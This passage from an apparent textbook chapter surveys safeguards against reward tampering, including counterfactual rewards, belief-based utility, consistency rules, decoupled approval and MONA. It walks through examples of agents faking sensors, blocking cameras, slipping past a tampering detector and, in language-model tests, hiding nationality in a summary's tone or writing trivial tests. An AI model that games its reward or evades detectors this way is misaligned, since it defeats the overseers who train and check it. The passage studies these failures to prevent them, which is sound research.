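A third design doesn't need a likelihood. The designers choose a fixed safe policy that hardly influences the user. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed that policy, and uses that predicted function to score the plans it is actually considering. Its real actions don't change what would have happened under the safe policy, so it can't raise a plan's score by influencing the reward function.

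In the gridworld, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would have led to the settings that reward diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. If the safe policy were instead to stay on the starting square, the user would never have corrected the settings, and the agent would gather rocks.

The prediction is reliable only if the agent can learn what leads the user to make corrections, and if this is the same in the real and imagined worlds. Even then, the agent will ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined world. Suppose a cleaning robot scratches the floor and its owner changes its settings to stop it. In the imagined world, the robot follows a safe policy of standing still, so the owner has no scratches to respond to and leaves the settings alone. The real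 robot therefore ignores the new settings and carries on.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a safeguard for both learning designs, in which the agent plans for changes to its reward function but ignores possible changes to the process by which it learns that function. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from replacing the process, for example with one that always returns the current reward function.

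### Rewarding what the agent believes

All these designs protect the reward function, but most still let the agent feed it false inputs. One solution is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the function could reward the agent only for moving one square up, then one to the right, and stopping, which delivers the real diamond. But designers who can write such a function already know what the agent should do, and could program it to do that instead.

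In Hibbard's more practical proposal, the agent builds a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from that model. He compares this to caring about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are rather than what he observes. In the diagram, observations now affect the reward only through the agent's beliefs. If the agent knows that a diamond in its view is fake, seeing it doesn't change its belief about where the real one is.

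In one of his examples, the agent observes a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the variable. If it observes the variable, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. It can also replace its observations with any values, but then it would lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

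This agent protects its view of the world because it needs the information. In a fully predictable world that it already understands, it would neither lose nor gain anything by covering its camera. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two examples but does not prove that it works for agents in general.

The gridworld with fake diamonds meets the conditions. The agent starts with a clear view, and all the fakes disappear if it tries to add a fifth. The real diamond's position can therefore still affect what the agent sees later, so a model trained to predict observations will tend to track it. If the fakes were permanent and filled the whole view, later observations would contain no information about the real diamond, and training might produce a model that didn't represent it.

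### Finding the goal inside the world model

The hardest part of this approach is specifying which part of the world model the agent should care about. The agent needs a utility function before it has learned its model, so the designers have to describe the part they mean and rely on the description matching something in the model later. Hibbard uses descriptions such as "the environment variable that is observed", which match exactly one variable in his small examples. In a larger model, a description might match nothing or several things. He suggests "1 when John Smith is healthy" as a more realistic goal. To use it, the agent would have to find John Smith in its model, and then his health.

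If the model is a neural network, its state is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Designers could train a second network to tell from those numbers whether the floor is clean, using cases in which they had checked the floor themselves. But if the camera had a clear view in all those cases, "the floor is clean" and "the camera shows a clean floor" would fit them equally well. To distinguish the two, the designers would need cases in which the camera was wrong and they knew the true state of the floor. A capable agent might still find a way to fool the camera that none of their cases covered.

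A reward function that interprets an agent's beliefs correctly can also stop doing so when the agent's world model changes. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches to the second model and the reward function stays the same, the function will reward the opposite behaviour. A realistic agent may therefore resist changes to its world model, including further training. An ignorant agent has no reason to resist, but its designers must make sure that the reward function still interprets the new model correctly. Otherwise, the agent may enter belief states to which the function wrongly assigns high reward.

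### Treating reward as evidence and restricting actions

In Everitt and Hutter's design, the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to bring about states with high utility. This alone doesn't prevent tampering. They prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, because it can arrange to receive evidence for a goal that is easy to satisfy.

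In their chess example, the agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report +1 whatever happens. It starts with a probability of two thirds that a loss has a utility of −1 and one third that it has a utility of +1. If it loses and reads +1, only the second possibility fits, so it becomes certain that losing is good. It predicts this and values the plan at 1, compared with 0 for a neutral position.

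The remedy compares two predictions of the reward. Since the agent knows that it has fixed the sensor, it predicts +1 with certainty. Its beliefs about the goal, however, give a reward of +1 for a loss a probability of only one third. Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if the two predictions agree in every state s it might lead to:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r.

B is the agent's prediction of the reward it will observe, and C is the prediction that follows from its beliefs about the goal. The rule forbids losing with a fixed sensor. For the actions it allows, the value becomes

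V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

which no longer contains the reward. An honest loss is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The rule forbids actions that would shift the agent's beliefs about its goal in a direction it can predict beforehand. The agent can still learn about its goal, just as looking inside a fridge should change your estimate of whether there is milk in it, even though deciding to open it shouldn't.

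Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy world with 20 states and ten possible utility functions. The ordinary agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent had only honest states to choose from. Their test didn't use the rocks-and-diamonds world, but we can apply the rule there by treating a whole plan as one action. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the user wants diamonds or rocks. If it flips the diamond parameter and gathers everything, it will observe a reward of 3. It believes that collection is worth either −1 or 1, so the rule forbids the plan but allows the agent to visit the user and then gather the diamond.

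The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the two predictions to agree exactly whenever the sensor is honest, since even a small mismatch would rule out honest actions. In the toy world, the researchers achieved this agreement by adjusting the agent's beliefs to fit two states they knew to be honest. They did not settle how to do this for a realistic agent.

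### Feedback on a different action

Developers can't write a decision rule directly into a trained network, but they can change what its training rewards. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) replaces ordinary rewards with a supervisor's approval. The supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its later effects, and training uses only the rating for the current step.

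The agent also gets its ratings for actions other than the ones it takes. At each step it draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Only the second action's rating affects training. This removes the path from an action to the feedback on that same action. (Africa and Ting's honest condition, by contrast, separated a model's grade for its answer from its reward.)

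Suppose the supervisor gives working a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, and tampering adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. With ordinary feedback, the agent gets 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. With separate feedback, tampering raises the rating of whichever action the agent happened to ask about. If it tampers 1% of the time, the average rating is 1.1 for working and 0.1 for tampering. The average for working stays 1 point higher however often the agent tampers.

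The same result follows from the REINFORCE formula. The extra 10 multiplies ∇ log π(k | s), where k is the action the agent asked about. This factor averages to zero over the agent's choices of k, and k doesn't depend on whether the agent tampered, so tampering doesn't change the average update.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry.

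| Source of feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval and the short horizon produced most of the improvement, and asking about a separate action added a smaller gain. The remaining 6% is probably mostly accidental, since the agent with a secure reward disturbed the blocks just as often. With a different learning method, tampering fell from 26% to 12% when the agent asked about a separate action. These figures are averages of only two training runs.

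The detector had reliably caught tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount, so it doesn't cover an action that raises only its own ratings. It also wouldn't cover the rocks-and-diamonds world if that world's parameters determined the ratings, because flipping the rock parameter changes the value of moving rocks but not of moving diamonds. The supervisor in the experiment was also unusually good because it was a network trained on the true rewards. A person would make more mistakes and would have to judge actions without seeing their results.

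### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

Some tampering takes several steps, and the early ones bring no reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive to prepare for it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training scores each action by

r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The rewards that actually follow don't count. This cuts every path from an action to later rewards, so the agent can't gain by setting up a trick for later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

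In one gridworld test, an agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. If the intended solution takes 10 steps, it earns 0.90. If the agent takes 25 steps to block the camera with one box and then push both in, it earns 1.75. Ordinary training therefore favours blocking the camera, but under MONA, blocking it brings no immediate reward and little approval.

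In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports, using the original project's data, that a neural network agent tampered in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after training with MONA. The MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared MONA with ordinary training on two language-model tasks, using the same feedback for both. In the first, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass. Models trained with MONA got lower scores in training but wrote much better programs.

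In the second task, a model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA model made about the best decisions possible without that information, and changing the nationality did not affect them.

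The overseer must base approval on a forecast of an action's results, not on the results themselves. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the model hid the nationality again. The drawback of this requirement is that the agent won't learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

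The overseer in the box-pushing experiment could calculate the correct approval exactly. Heath replaced it with networks that had learned to predict whether behaviour would be intended. The best agent never tampered, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent had very little training, so this result doesn't show how well learned approval could work.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. A model could still write a program that hard-codes the expected test answers. A self-modifying agent could also make a single edit that causes it to fail much later. Since the agent ignores later rewards, it would have a reason to avoid such an edit only if the overseer foresaw the failure.

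### What the trained network learns

Removing a path changes what an idealised planner pursues, because the planner uses the designers' formula to choose its actions. In a trained network, the formula only determines which behaviour training strengthens. Everitt and colleagues say they consider only the objective used in training, not the goals a learned model might have of its own. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes the incentive to learn multi-step tricks but doesn't guarantee that the trained model won't use any.

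In CoinRun, the agent had a correct reward and no way to tamper with it, yet it still learned the wrong goal. Similarly, a network that learns from separate feedback and behaves perfectly throughout training may have learned to do the task, to do whatever its supervisor would approve, or to get a high rating by any available means. If tampering never brought a higher rating in training, all three goals would have led to the same behaviour.

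Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could still tamper in new situations after training that gave it no incentive to. To find out, experimenters would have to put the trained network in a situation where these goals lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.
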